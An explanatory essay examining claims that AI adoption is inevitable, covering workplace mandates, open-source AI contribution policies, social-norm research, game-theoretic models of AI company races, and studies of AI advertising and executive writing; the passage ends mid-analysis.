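# The Claim That AI Is Inevitable: Marketing, Institutional Rules and Public Attitudes

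## Norms, attitudes and how software projects set rules on AI

Executives who sell AI, and managers who want their staff to use it, often describe its spread as inevitable. Meanwhile, organisations keep writing their own rules about how much AI they will accept, and these rules differ from one organisation to another.

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, told managers in an email that "using AI is no longer optional", as Davis reported in *‘No Longer Optional’* (2025). She also told them to consider employees' use of AI tools in performance reviews. A year later the people who run Godot (2026), an open-source video game engine, instead restricted AI use: "We require all code to be human authored." They allow AI for menial tasks such as code completion, provided contributors disclose any part it had in writing the code.

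Liuson's sentence was an instruction worded as a description, and she had the authority to make it true. Microsoft was acting as an employer here, but it also sells AI tools. Godot openly announced its policy as a decision, and the policy is stricter than most. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026, whereas RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of more than 80 organisations, found that most of those with a formal policy allow AI-assisted work on conditions.

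### Descriptive, injunctive and perceived norms

A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, illustrate the difference with an online meeting. If everyone has a camera on, the descriptive norm is to keep cameras on. The injunctive norm is about how the others would judge someone who switched theirs off, which is harder for a newcomer to learn because they can see the cameras but have to guess the opinions.

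Suppose eight people are on a video call and all of them would prefer to have their cameras off. Each leaves theirs on because the others do, and assumes from this that switching off would look rude. That belief is a perceived norm, which is what a person thinks others do or approve of. All eight are right about what the others do, but they wrongly believe the others would mind if they switched off, even though nobody has lied or made a rule.

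Psychologists call this sort of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance, and the best-known case comes from surveys of Princeton undergraduates that Prentice and Miller published in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds published studies so that AI agents can play the participants, describes them. In the first survey, 132 students rated, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which cannot be true of students in general. A survey of 242 more students added a question about friends, varied the order of the questions, and found the same gap. In the last of the rebuilt surveys, which asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, the misperception was correlated with doing less about the issue and feeling more alienated. The correlations don't show whether feeling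 out of step made students passive.

People's guesses about AI use can be much more accurate. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at one American liberal arts college guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using it. The figures are close partly because the questions were worded differently. The 62.0% includes anyone who used AI at least occasionally during the semester, for any purpose. The share who regularly used it for schoolwork would presumably be lower, which would make the guesses look too high. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates of everyone else's use. They may have copied their friends or judged the college by them, but the researchers could not determine the direction of influence.

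### Attitude, adoption and what people think others think

An attitude is how favourably a person judges something. Adoption is actual use, whether the person chose it or an employer required it. Attitudes and adoption are easy to confuse with each other and with perceived norms.

An insurance clerk might dislike AI because she finds its letters glib and would rather write her own, but still use it every day because her manager can see how often she does. She might also think her colleagues love it because they often post its output in the office chat, even though she does the same despite disliking it.

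Marta would count as a critic of AI in an opinion poll and as a keen user in the usage logs. If someone asked her how the office feels about AI, she would describe an enthusiasm that may not exist. These answers don't contradict each other, because her opinion, her use and her view of the office are separate and would change for different reasons. If her manager stopped counting her use, it would probably fall, but her opinion would stay the same. If a colleague circulated an anonymous poll in which half the office shared her distaste, she would revise her view of the office, possibly without changing her habits. A headline figure of nine in ten employees using AI would describe only Marta's behaviour.

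Some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use) or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Usage figures from such workplaces can be poor evidence that staff are doing useful work with AI, let alone that they like it. In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues found that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task at a medical-device company that required 200 queries a month.

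Employers can also shift perceived norms without looking at behaviour. In Shopify's *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), a memo to all staff at the e-commerce company, chief executive Tobi Lütke announced that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. According to Southern's *Shopify CEO* (2026), he has since said that the answers "didn't matter" and that asking the question can give a company a reputation to live up to. If he is right, the question worked by shaping employees' idea of what sort of company they worked for.

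A company's staff handbook may also encourage AI use that managers privately do not respect, so it can be an unreliable guide to the injunctive norm. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors were told whether an employee had used AI and then decided whether to trust the employee's report. They were not judging the quality of the work. Employees had a 68% chance of earning the supervisor's trust if they had not used AI and a 24% chance if they had. Tangermann adds that the penalty exists even at workplaces that encourage AI.

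### Frames, and why testing one takes random assignment

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that makes some questions about it look open and others closed. For example, a council that asks residents which route a bypass should take frames the decision to build it as settled. The council can do this without saying anything false. Its form has no option for rejecting the bypass, though residents who oppose it can still write in to say so.

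Inevitability framing presents AI adoption as settled, so that the only open question is how to adapt. Lütke told Shopify staff in a memo that he did not think it "feasible" to opt out of learning to apply AI, though they were "welcome to try". A post published by CNCF, a foundation for cloud-computing software, uses the same frame: "The question is not whether AI belongs in open source", but how to integrate it responsibly. Yet the post was written to explain why one project, Kyverno, had just adopted a policy on AI use, after somebody noticed twenty proposed changes arriving in fifteen minutes. People can accept the frame and still set limits on AI, so it is an unreliable guide to their rules.

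Showing that the inevitability frame changes minds is much harder than showing that people use it. Job van der Voort, chief executive of the HR company Remote, said that "AI will run the world" in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course* (Royle, 2026). He made the course compulsory for about 2,000 employees, on paid time, and warned that anyone who skipped it would not get a "meeting expectations" rating. "So everybody did it," he said. The warning alone would explain the full attendance, and finishing the course does not show that employees thought well of AI.

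If Remote had surveyed attitudes before and after and found an improvement, the reason might have been that the tools got better or that the unhappiest staff left. Comparing people who have heard a lot of inevitability talk with people who have heard little could also mislead, because those who follow what technology executives say may have liked AI to begin with.

Random assignment removes these rival explanations. A researcher randomly assigns each person to read either the message or something else, ideally a text with the same facts but without the frame. Each person has two possible attitudes at the end of the study: *Y₁* if they read the message and *Y₀* if they don't. The message's effect on that person is *Y₁ − Y₀*, which nobody can observe because each person is in only one group. But if the groups were formed at random, the average attitude among people who read the message is an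 unbiased estimate of the average *Y₁* for everyone in the study, and the other group's average is an unbiased estimate of the average *Y₀*. The difference between the two group averages estimates the message's average effect. Prior liking for AI, age, job and unmeasured traits will be similar in both groups, apart from chance differences that matter less as the groups grow.

The result is only an average, so it can show that a message changed minds without showing whose. An average effect of zero might mean that the message changed nobody's attitude, or that half the readers came to like AI more and the other half came to like it less.

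In an experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues, participants living in the United Kingdom read a story in which they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. The researchers varied whether the people around the newcomer usually consulted an AI tool or a senior analyst, whether those people were colleagues or a superior, and whether the story had the newcomer follow this norm. In all eight versions, the client was disappointed with the report. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version, then measured regret with a five-item scale.

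Choosing AI produced more regret on average than choosing the analyst, but the difference was smaller when AI was the norm. Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the story, so an existing dislike of AI is not a good explanation for the smaller difference. The researchers later dropped people who failed a memory check on the story, which can unbalance the groups slightly. A larger limitation is that the study measured regret over an imagined failure, not attitudes to AI or decisions to use it.

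### How an open-source project takes in code

A frame works only if it influences how people think, but Godot's rule can work without doing so because of how open-source projects accept contributions.

An open-source project publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone copy, use and change it. A contributor is anyone who offers a change back. They edit their own copy of the code and open a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the edit, displayed line by line for discussion. Automated tests usually run on it. Then a maintainer, one of the people with authority to accept changes, has to review it. According to the CNCF post, someone must read and understand the change, check that it is correct and secure, and consider whether the project can maintain it for years. Reviewers usually have questions for the contributor, and a second person usually reviews the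 change too. A maintainer merges the change into the official code only after this review.

Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind the programming language Zig, writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to coach a newcomer through it. Cro argues that the coaching helps the project later, when some newcomers become trusted regulars who fix their own mistakes and share the work. Reviewing a first pull request is therefore a bet on the person who sent it. On this view, even a flawless AI-written patch can be a poor use of a reviewer's time, since the reviewer has trained nobody.

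Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, link the growth in contributions to the ease of generating code with AI. Godot's maintainers say that a pull request now takes less effort to make, but reviewing one takes as much work as before, and the number of people available to do it has stayed the same. They admit that they were short of reviewers long before AI and had managed to ignore the shortage.

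Projects respond through a contribution policy, the published rules on what outsiders may submit and how. Maintainers can enforce these rules because they don't have to merge anyone's changes. They can refuse a change because of its quality, its size, or the way its author produced it. They can also restrict who submits changes at all. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that GitHub, where many projects keep their code, now lets maintainers reserve pull requests for approved collaborators. Maintainers can do all this without catching every offender. Cro recalls contributors who denied using a language model but revealed it in the follow-up discussion, and no doubt others were more careful. Even if some people evade a ban, it establishes what maintainers may reject without further argument.

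A project's ban on AI-written code doesn't apply to copies of the project, called forks, because an open-source licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it as they please. Willison (2026) describes an example involving the programming language Zig, which bans AI-written contributions. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, was written in Zig, and its developers kept their own fork of the language. They used AI heavily, made compiling Bun four times faster, and said they had no plans to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have refused the patch anyway, for reasons of language design. Zig's maintainers had no say over the fork or over the Bun developers' later decision to leave the language. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, AI did most of the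 rewriting, and the lead developer gave reliability as the reason for the switch.

A rule on AI can cover more projects when the organisation that makes it owns the servers. Members of Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts other people's software projects, voted 358 to 144 to bar "vibe-coded" projects, roughly those a model wrote on request (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). A project that objects can still move to another host.

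Liuson's email also had limited reach. It applied only to people who worked for her, and a programmer at another firm could ignore it, just as Bun's developers ignored Zig's policy in their own fork. If such rules matter beyond the organisations that make them, a likely route is through perceived norms. Outsiders hear of a rule and revise their idea of what others do, what others approve of, or what they can defend in public without seeming extreme (a range often called the Overton window). That is a guess, and so is the widespread assumption that telling people AI is inevitable makes them like it more. They might talk themselves into approval (rationalisation) or resist more strongly (reactance). Whether an organisation's rule changes what outsiders accept and whether inevitability framing changes attitudes are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

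## What the claim that AI is inevitable says, and whether it holds

People who call AI inevitable may be making any of four claims:

1. AI capabilities will keep improving.
2. Most people and firms will adopt AI.
3. Competition makes restraint futile, because anyone who holds back loses ground to rivals who don't.
4. You should therefore adopt AI now.

The first three are predictions and the last is advice. A manager who says "AI is coming, so learn to use it" moves from prediction to advice. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 objects to a similar step, from saying that nobody can stop AI to saying that everybody should adopt it as fast as possible. The blogger points out that nobody can stop death either, and hardly anyone concludes that we should speed it up.

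### Why evidence for one claim does not establish the next

There is strong evidence that AI capabilities are improving. Willison titled a November 2026 post "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months" (large language models, or LLMs, are the kind of system behind chatbots). The claim that capabilities will keep improving is still a forecast. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini advises wide margins of error because he thinks it entirely possible that the current approach will keep working, but also possible that something will prove harder than expected.

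Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who fits S-shaped curves to the growth of technologies, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States.

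Even if AI's capabilities keep improving, people may not use it. The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power stations even though engineers knew how to build them. Zig's maintainers reject AI-written patches regardless of quality. "Adoption" can also mean very different things, since an office whose staff tidy their emails with a chatbot and an office that has replaced its staff with AI would both count as adopters. Brown, in a blog post, expects adoption to keep rising but does not think it inevitable that AI will replace whole workforces.

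Wide adoption also doesn't show that restraint is futile. Willison quotes the entrepreneur Anil Dash, who wrote in September 2025 that LLM apps top nearly every app store because people choose to download them, and that scathing criticism had done nothing to slow adoption. Dash also attributed much of the adoption to default bundling, in which a company adds AI to a product that people already have. If a government banned bundling, that part of usage might fall. Willison also quotes the data scientist Max Woolf, who expects LLMs to survive even if OpenAI collapses, because they are useful and some demand will always exist. Woolf is probably right, but LLMs can survive without any particular school or software project having to use them.

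Finally, even if nobody can stop AI, adopting it today might not be sensible. The owner of a translation agency might be certain that she will use AI for half her work within five years. But if the software costs $10,000 this year and will cost $2,000 next year (both figures invented), she has a reason to wait. Falling costs make her more likely to adopt AI eventually, but they weaken the argument for adopting it now.

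The usual reply is that early users gain skills that latecomers will lack. In *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, Furze, who writes about AI in education, doubts that this is true of basic skills. He says he has never met an Australian student in the final year of school who couldn't operate a smartphone, though he knows of no school that teaches it. Companies design chatbots to be just as easy to use. But learning where a model makes mistakes in legal translation, for example, could take months of practice, and an agency that started early might have a lead. So whether to adopt now depends on the work and the price, and someone who is right about where AI is heading could still make the wrong choice.

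### The case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make an unusually thorough case for inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that AI will eventually do virtually every job, whatever people decide. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor.

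The claim that AI is inevitable is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and people can only adapt. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, describes it as the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them.

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions can only come in certain orders, because each depends on earlier ones, and that once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon makes the next. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities on a street grid.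 Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

They also deal with the obvious exceptions. The United States could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it has hardly tempted anyone yet because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.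 They conclude that people may delay a technology or regulate its use, but cannot forgo it altogether if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

They think AI offers one, since in principle a machine can perform any task. They also expect full automation to beat tools that assist people, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Any country that refused the technology would quickly fall behind.

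Cheaper models have since strengthened their case. In November 2026 Willison wrote a post about running a model on his laptop that can help interpret the internal workings of other models. No government could easily recall a program that people everywhere keep on their own machines.

The evidence from history is weaker than it looks. Hall and Héroult show that the world did not depend on one inventor for cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so we can't infer from their case what would have happened if both countries had banned the research. The Aztecs and the Spanish are also an awkward example, because Cortés had crossed an ocean to reach the Aztecs, who had no ships that could cross it.

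Barnett and colleagues also allow for delay, which matters a great deal to people living through it. Thirty years is short in the history of technology, but it is most of a working life. An accountant whose job survives until she retires has kept what she wanted, even if AI takes over the work afterwards.

Other critics question how far the determinism goes. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more of a determinist than most and thinks that how a society produces things does a lot to shape it. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation, which somebody has to fund and control. Even so, Keller disputes the essay, because its case for automation turning out well is a paragraph and a half of possibilities without evidence. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still steer technology by developing some kinds ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accepts that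 humanity is not very coordinated at present, but replies that it could become more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose among technologies. This reply is speculative, as is the assumption that countries will always be as bad at agreeing as they are now.

### The argument from competition

A common argument inside AI companies, according to Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, is that if they don't build human-level AI then someone else will, and less responsibly. Set out in full, it has five premises:

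1. AI gives those who build or use it a large advantage over those who don't.
2. The advantage comes so quickly that anyone who waits can't catch up.
3. Nothing else provides the same advantage.
4. Nobody can make all the rivals hold back.
5. If one rival holds back voluntarily, the others won't follow.

If all five premises are true, anyone who holds back ends up worse off and prevents nothing. The premises are more plausible for some rivals than for others. A bakery without a chatbot is unlikely to lose its customers to one that has it. The argument is much stronger for armies, and Eisikovits grants that a country has reason to worry if its adversaries are building autonomous weapons. He objects that people who fully accept the argument stop considering arms control, in effect taking the fourth premise for granted.

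A small example shows how much depends on that premise. Two AI companies, A and B, have each finished a powerful model. Each can hold it back for a year of safety testing or race to release it. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 3 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, when they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises would not solve it, because each company would still gain 2 by breaking its promise.

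Now suppose a regulator fines any company that races. The fine costs the company 4, and inspectors catch 75% of offenders, so racing costs 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average. Subtract 3 from every payoff to a company that races:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by holding back whatever B does (6 against 5, or 1 against 0), and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore hold back, although neither has become more public-spirited. If *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine, a company does better by holding back when *pF* > 2, since 2 is what it gains by racing. With a fine of 4, inspectors need to catch more than half of offenders. If they catch only a quarter, the average fine for racing is 1 and both companies still race.

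A company racing to develop AI can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone, because it would lose by stopping alone but gain if everyone stopped.

Companies might even hold back without a regulator if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Let *d* be how much a company values next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back forever is worth 6/(1 − *d*), while racing now is worth 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *d* is 0.4 or more, so the companies would not need to be especially patient. But if one year's lead is enough to win the market for good, the loser has no later round in which to punish the winner. This is why the second premise, about speed, matters so much to people who think restraint is hopeless.

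Real agreements are harder to enforce than the table suggests. There are more than two countries, no regulator sits above them, and they may disagree about what counts as racing. Inspectors also have to find offenders. American encryption controls failed partly because anyone could copy the software across a border unnoticed. Training the largest AI models takes buildings full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find, though someone could still copy a finished model. An agreement to limit the largest training runs therefore looks more feasible than an agreement to stop people using models they already have.

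### "Inevitabilism" and its critics

Critics of inevitability talk call it "inevitabilism". In *The sound of inevitability*, a short 2025 post, Renner says he learned the word from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and he applies it to LLMs. He argues that people who frame a future as inevitable can then accuse anyone who expects a different one of ignoring reality. He compares this to a trick a champion debater taught him, which is to make sure the conversation takes place on your terms.

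Renner's examples show that the word can cover different kinds of statements. He quotes Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, as saying that people who use AI will replace those who don't, which is a claim about competition. He also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng calling AI "the new electricity", which is only a comparison.

The complaint about inevitabilism is older than the word's use for LLMs. Before *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* appeared in The Convivial Society, its writer collected examples on an earlier blog under the name "Borg Complex". The symptoms included predicting a bleak future for people who refuse to assimilate. By 2026 Best, in *The Inevitablists*, was using "inevitabilism" without tying it to Zuboff's subject, and objected that it "disguises a choice as a condition". The word is useful for describing how people argue, but someone who argues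 this way can still be right about the future.

The same problem affects an objection from Mar Hicks, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia. According to a summary of Hicks's Fast Company interview, *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable*, the history of technology suggests that pronouncements about AI and work are better understood as marketing that creates hype, wins users and eventually deskills jobs. Vendors do gain if people believe them, which is a good reason to check what they say, but they may still have evidence for it.

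Hicks has a better argument about procedure. In the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A*, Hicks says that companies, school districts and university administrators all pressed people to use generative AI in 2023 and skipped critical conversations about whether to adopt it. It is hard to see how anyone could know before having these conversations that they would change nothing, as a defender of inevitability might argue, especially when a university is deciding what to buy for its own students.

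Furze distinguishes ubiquity from inevitability. He accepts that AI is everywhere in education and that students use it, but denies that this determines how people will use it or what form it will take. He quotes Marc Watkins, who calls generative AI "unavoidable, not inevitable", meaning that teachers have to deal with it now, whatever anyone promises about its future.

Furze also argues from the history of electricity, which he thinks could easily have gone another way, though he admits that nobody can say whether some equivalent would have developed instead. Barnett and colleagues could agree with him, since they predict only *roughly* the same technologies in *roughly* the same order. The two sides disagree about how much the details matter. For a teacher choosing between a chatbot that writes essays and one that asks students questions, the details matter more than whether both count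 as AI.

Fisher and Severini question the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks, will transform society. They argue that anyone who makes this forecast has to assume that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that long stretches of the past are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who calls AGI likely needs these assumptions to be probable, but calling it inevitable requires being certain of all of them.

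Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three assumptions has a 90% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9³, or about 73%, which is likely but far from certain. Recent progress should raise anyone's estimate for the first assumption. The growth assumption is probably stricter than a defender of the claim needs, since AI could transform society without growing exponentially forever. Even so, the paper is right that calling AI "inevitable" requires much more evidence than calling it "likely".

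The debate article *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025) makes a more radical objection. It describes AI as irredeemably harmful and only seemingly inevitable, and sets out different ways of opposing it. Harmful technologies often spread, so the harm is no evidence that opposition will work. But if the article is right about the harm, the advice to adopt AI is weaker, because a person could expect AI to spread and still have good reason to resist it, as people resist a disease they don't expect to eradicate.

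### Two hard cases: school phones and human cloning

Smartphones in schools once looked settled too. As recently as 2018, individual teachers largely decided whether to restrict phones in American schools, according to *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026). By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on students' phones, and 22 of the states had passed theirs that year. Worldwide, UNESCO's education monitoring team counted 60 education systems with bans at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later, according to GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025). By March 2026 the team's count was 114, or 58% of countries, according to Business Today's *Not just distraction 114 countries now restrict phones in schools* (2026).

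Eisikovits used the early school phone bans as evidence that Americans could change course on something that had seemed inevitable. The bans disproved the prediction that schools would have to put up with phones in class, but they did not reverse the spread of smartphones. Students still own phones and get them back at the end of the day.

The bans also resemble the enforceable agreement between the two AI companies. A parent who takes away one child's phone may cut that child off from friends who still have theirs, but a school-wide rule affects everyone at once. Phones are easy to lock in a pouch, though, and a teacher would find it much harder to stop students from using AI for homework at home.

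Schools were able to impose phone bans, even if the academic benefit is small. Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, followed about 3.3 million American students and found that strict bans with lockable pouches raised yearly growth in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations, or one to two weeks of extra teaching. Barshay (2026) reports in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that this was the third major American study to find little or no academic benefit.

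Governments went much further with human cloning. After researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, and governments around the world took similar steps. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviewed back issues of the technology magazine *WIRED* and found that between 1997 and 2002 it routinely told readers that human cloning was coming anyway. In 1998, the physicist Richard Seed wrote in the magazine, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 promised a human clone within 12 months, but none arrived.

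It is less clear how much of this was due to the law. Karpf gives government much of the credit but also stresses that the science was hard. The Edinburgh team needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly. A university team working in secret would have had to lie to its ethics board and risk every member's career, with no public money and very little chance of success. The restrictions made a difficult project much harder, but nobody can say whether the scientific difficulty alone would have stopped it.

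Cloning shows that Seed was wrong to say "There's no way you can stop science," but it doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who say that people can forgo a technology with slow or modest benefits. However, no example could count against them if they decide afterwards that every technology people gave up must have offered too little or come too slowly. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say beforehand how large an advantage has to be and how soon it has to arrive.

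More cases might settle whether the claim holds. Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and says that many need much further analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he writes that they include strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. Some may turn out to be ordinary failures rather than cases of restraint. Early electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol cars simply because their batteries were poor.

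### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of rain, can affect whether they come true, because the companies and governments that read them also decide what to build. Similarly, if a respected analyst says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail for that reason.

Fisher and Severini think this is happening with AGI. Companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable want to build it first, and their competition makes it more likely. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI ever does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make the general point that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of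 Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes them at the start.

The effect depends on the payoffs. In the first table above, racing paid more whatever the other company did, so a forecast about the rival would have changed nothing. Now suppose that customers distrust a rushed model when a carefully tested one is on the way, so that a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 8. The other payoffs stay as they were, and there is no regulator:

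| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does, so it has to guess what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from holding back and 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above two-thirds.

Suppose each company starts out 80% sure that the other will hold back, so both hold back. Then a well-known analyst announces that a race is inevitable, and each company's confidence drops to 50%. Both now race, and the forecast comes true. With the same companies and the same payoffs, a reassuring forecast could have come true instead.

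The technology and the payoffs alone don't determine whether the analyst's forecast will come true, because the outcome also depends on who believes it. Even if the companies do race, the analyst was wrong to call the race inevitable, because that meant it would happen whatever the companies believed. Nobody has measured the real payoffs to AI companies, so it is unclear whether they are closer to this table or to the first one, in which racing is always the better choice.

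Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers would fail in 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Hardly anything went wrong. Hicks cites the historian Zachary Loeb, who explains that this was because many programmers spent the late 1990s fixing the code. Some people decided instead that the warnings had been hype.

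Repeating a forecast is not enough to make it come true, as *WIRED*'s failed forecasts about cloning show. Even if its readers believed them, very few had a laboratory in which to act on that belief. The readers of AI forecasts include executives with data centres and ministers with budgets, so their beliefs could make much more difference.

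## How vendors, employers and the press present AI as inevitable

A company can use advertisements and its executives' public statements to claim that AI is inevitable. It can also act as if the claim were true by turning AI on in a product people already use or requiring its own staff to use it. Newspapers can repeat the claim.

### What AI advertisements promise

*Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) analyses 53 promotional videos for generative AI products and identifies six patterns of hype. Inevitability is not among the patterns or the narrower categories and codes that make them up.

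The videos promoted 29 products that designers and other creative workers might use, including ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly and GitHub Copilot. Zhu and colleagues took nearly all the videos from companies' official YouTube channels, choosing launches, trailers and general introductions from August 2022 to July 2024 that had high view counts. They left out tutorials and influencers' advertisements.

The team divided the videos into 248 segments and recorded each segment's claims, visuals and sound. Zhu drafted 67 codes from 20 of the videos, with names such as "Magic" and "Last-Minute Lifesaver". The team merged these into 53, and Zhu applied them to the remaining videos. The team then discussed every code and classed it as hype or as responsible communication. This method lets researchers find tactics they had not anticipated, but the results depend a good deal on one person's reading.

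| Pattern | What the advertiser does | Videos (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | Hides how the product works or what its risks are, or calls it magic | 50 |
| Democratise AI | Promises that anyone can use it, or that it will free workers from dull tasks | 23 |
| Prophesy AI | Presents AI as the driver of a revolutionary future, or promotes unfinished features | 16 |
| Anthropomorphise AI | Describes the product as a companion or colleague | 15 |
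| AI washing | Borrows ChatGPT's name, makes a skewed comparison or offers AI as a cure-all | 11 |
| Fearmongering | Suggests that people without AI will miss out or become obsolete | 8 |

The figure of 50 is high partly because Zhu and colleagues counted any video without a disclosure about risks or compliance as mystifying AI, and 45 of the 53 had none. Without that criterion, their tables leave 27 videos, about half, that mystified AI through tactics such as hiding a disclaimer in tiny print.

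The pattern closest to an inevitability claim is "Prophesy AI". Most of the slogans in this group vaguely promise a new era, which a company can do without saying that the change will happen whatever people choose. One slogan is inevitability framing in the strict sense. In a video for businesses, Google asks, "How do you advertise in the era of AI", which leaves open only the question of how to adapt. Zhu and colleagues classified it under novelty. Other videos may also take AI's arrival for granted, but coders could not have recorded this because the list had no category for it.

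"Fearmongering" also comes close to presenting AI as inevitable, since people can only fall behind if others adopt AI. In a video for Jasper, a writing tool, an employee meets a product deadline with its help and wins a promotion. But only eight videos used the tactic. Three advertised Grammarly, and only one, from Microsoft, came from a large technology company. Even that count may be too high, because it includes a trailer for the search company Perplexity in which a young genius asks an eccentric inventor to help power a city for free, which is hard to see as a threat.

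Advertisers probably have a commercial reason not to dwell on inevitability. Convincing a viewer that everyone will use AI helps Grammarly no more than it helps its competitors. An advertisement has to sell a particular product, so it makes more sense to show that product doing something useful or amazing.

### What executives write

Executives have more use for the general claim that AI is inevitable, because they also address investors and governments. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examined 14 essays, articles and book chapters published between 2017 and 2025 by four executives and three investors. The executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors were Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Pérez-Urbina chose them from a list of 19 people with power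 over how AI is funded and built, because they had written the most on the subject.

Ten of the 14 texts combined the idea that technology will bring a better or even utopian world with the idea that it is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina used a single code for statements that technology is the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so the ten may include texts that did not call AI inevitable. For example, someone can think that vaccines were the main reason people began to live longer without thinking that their invention was inevitable.

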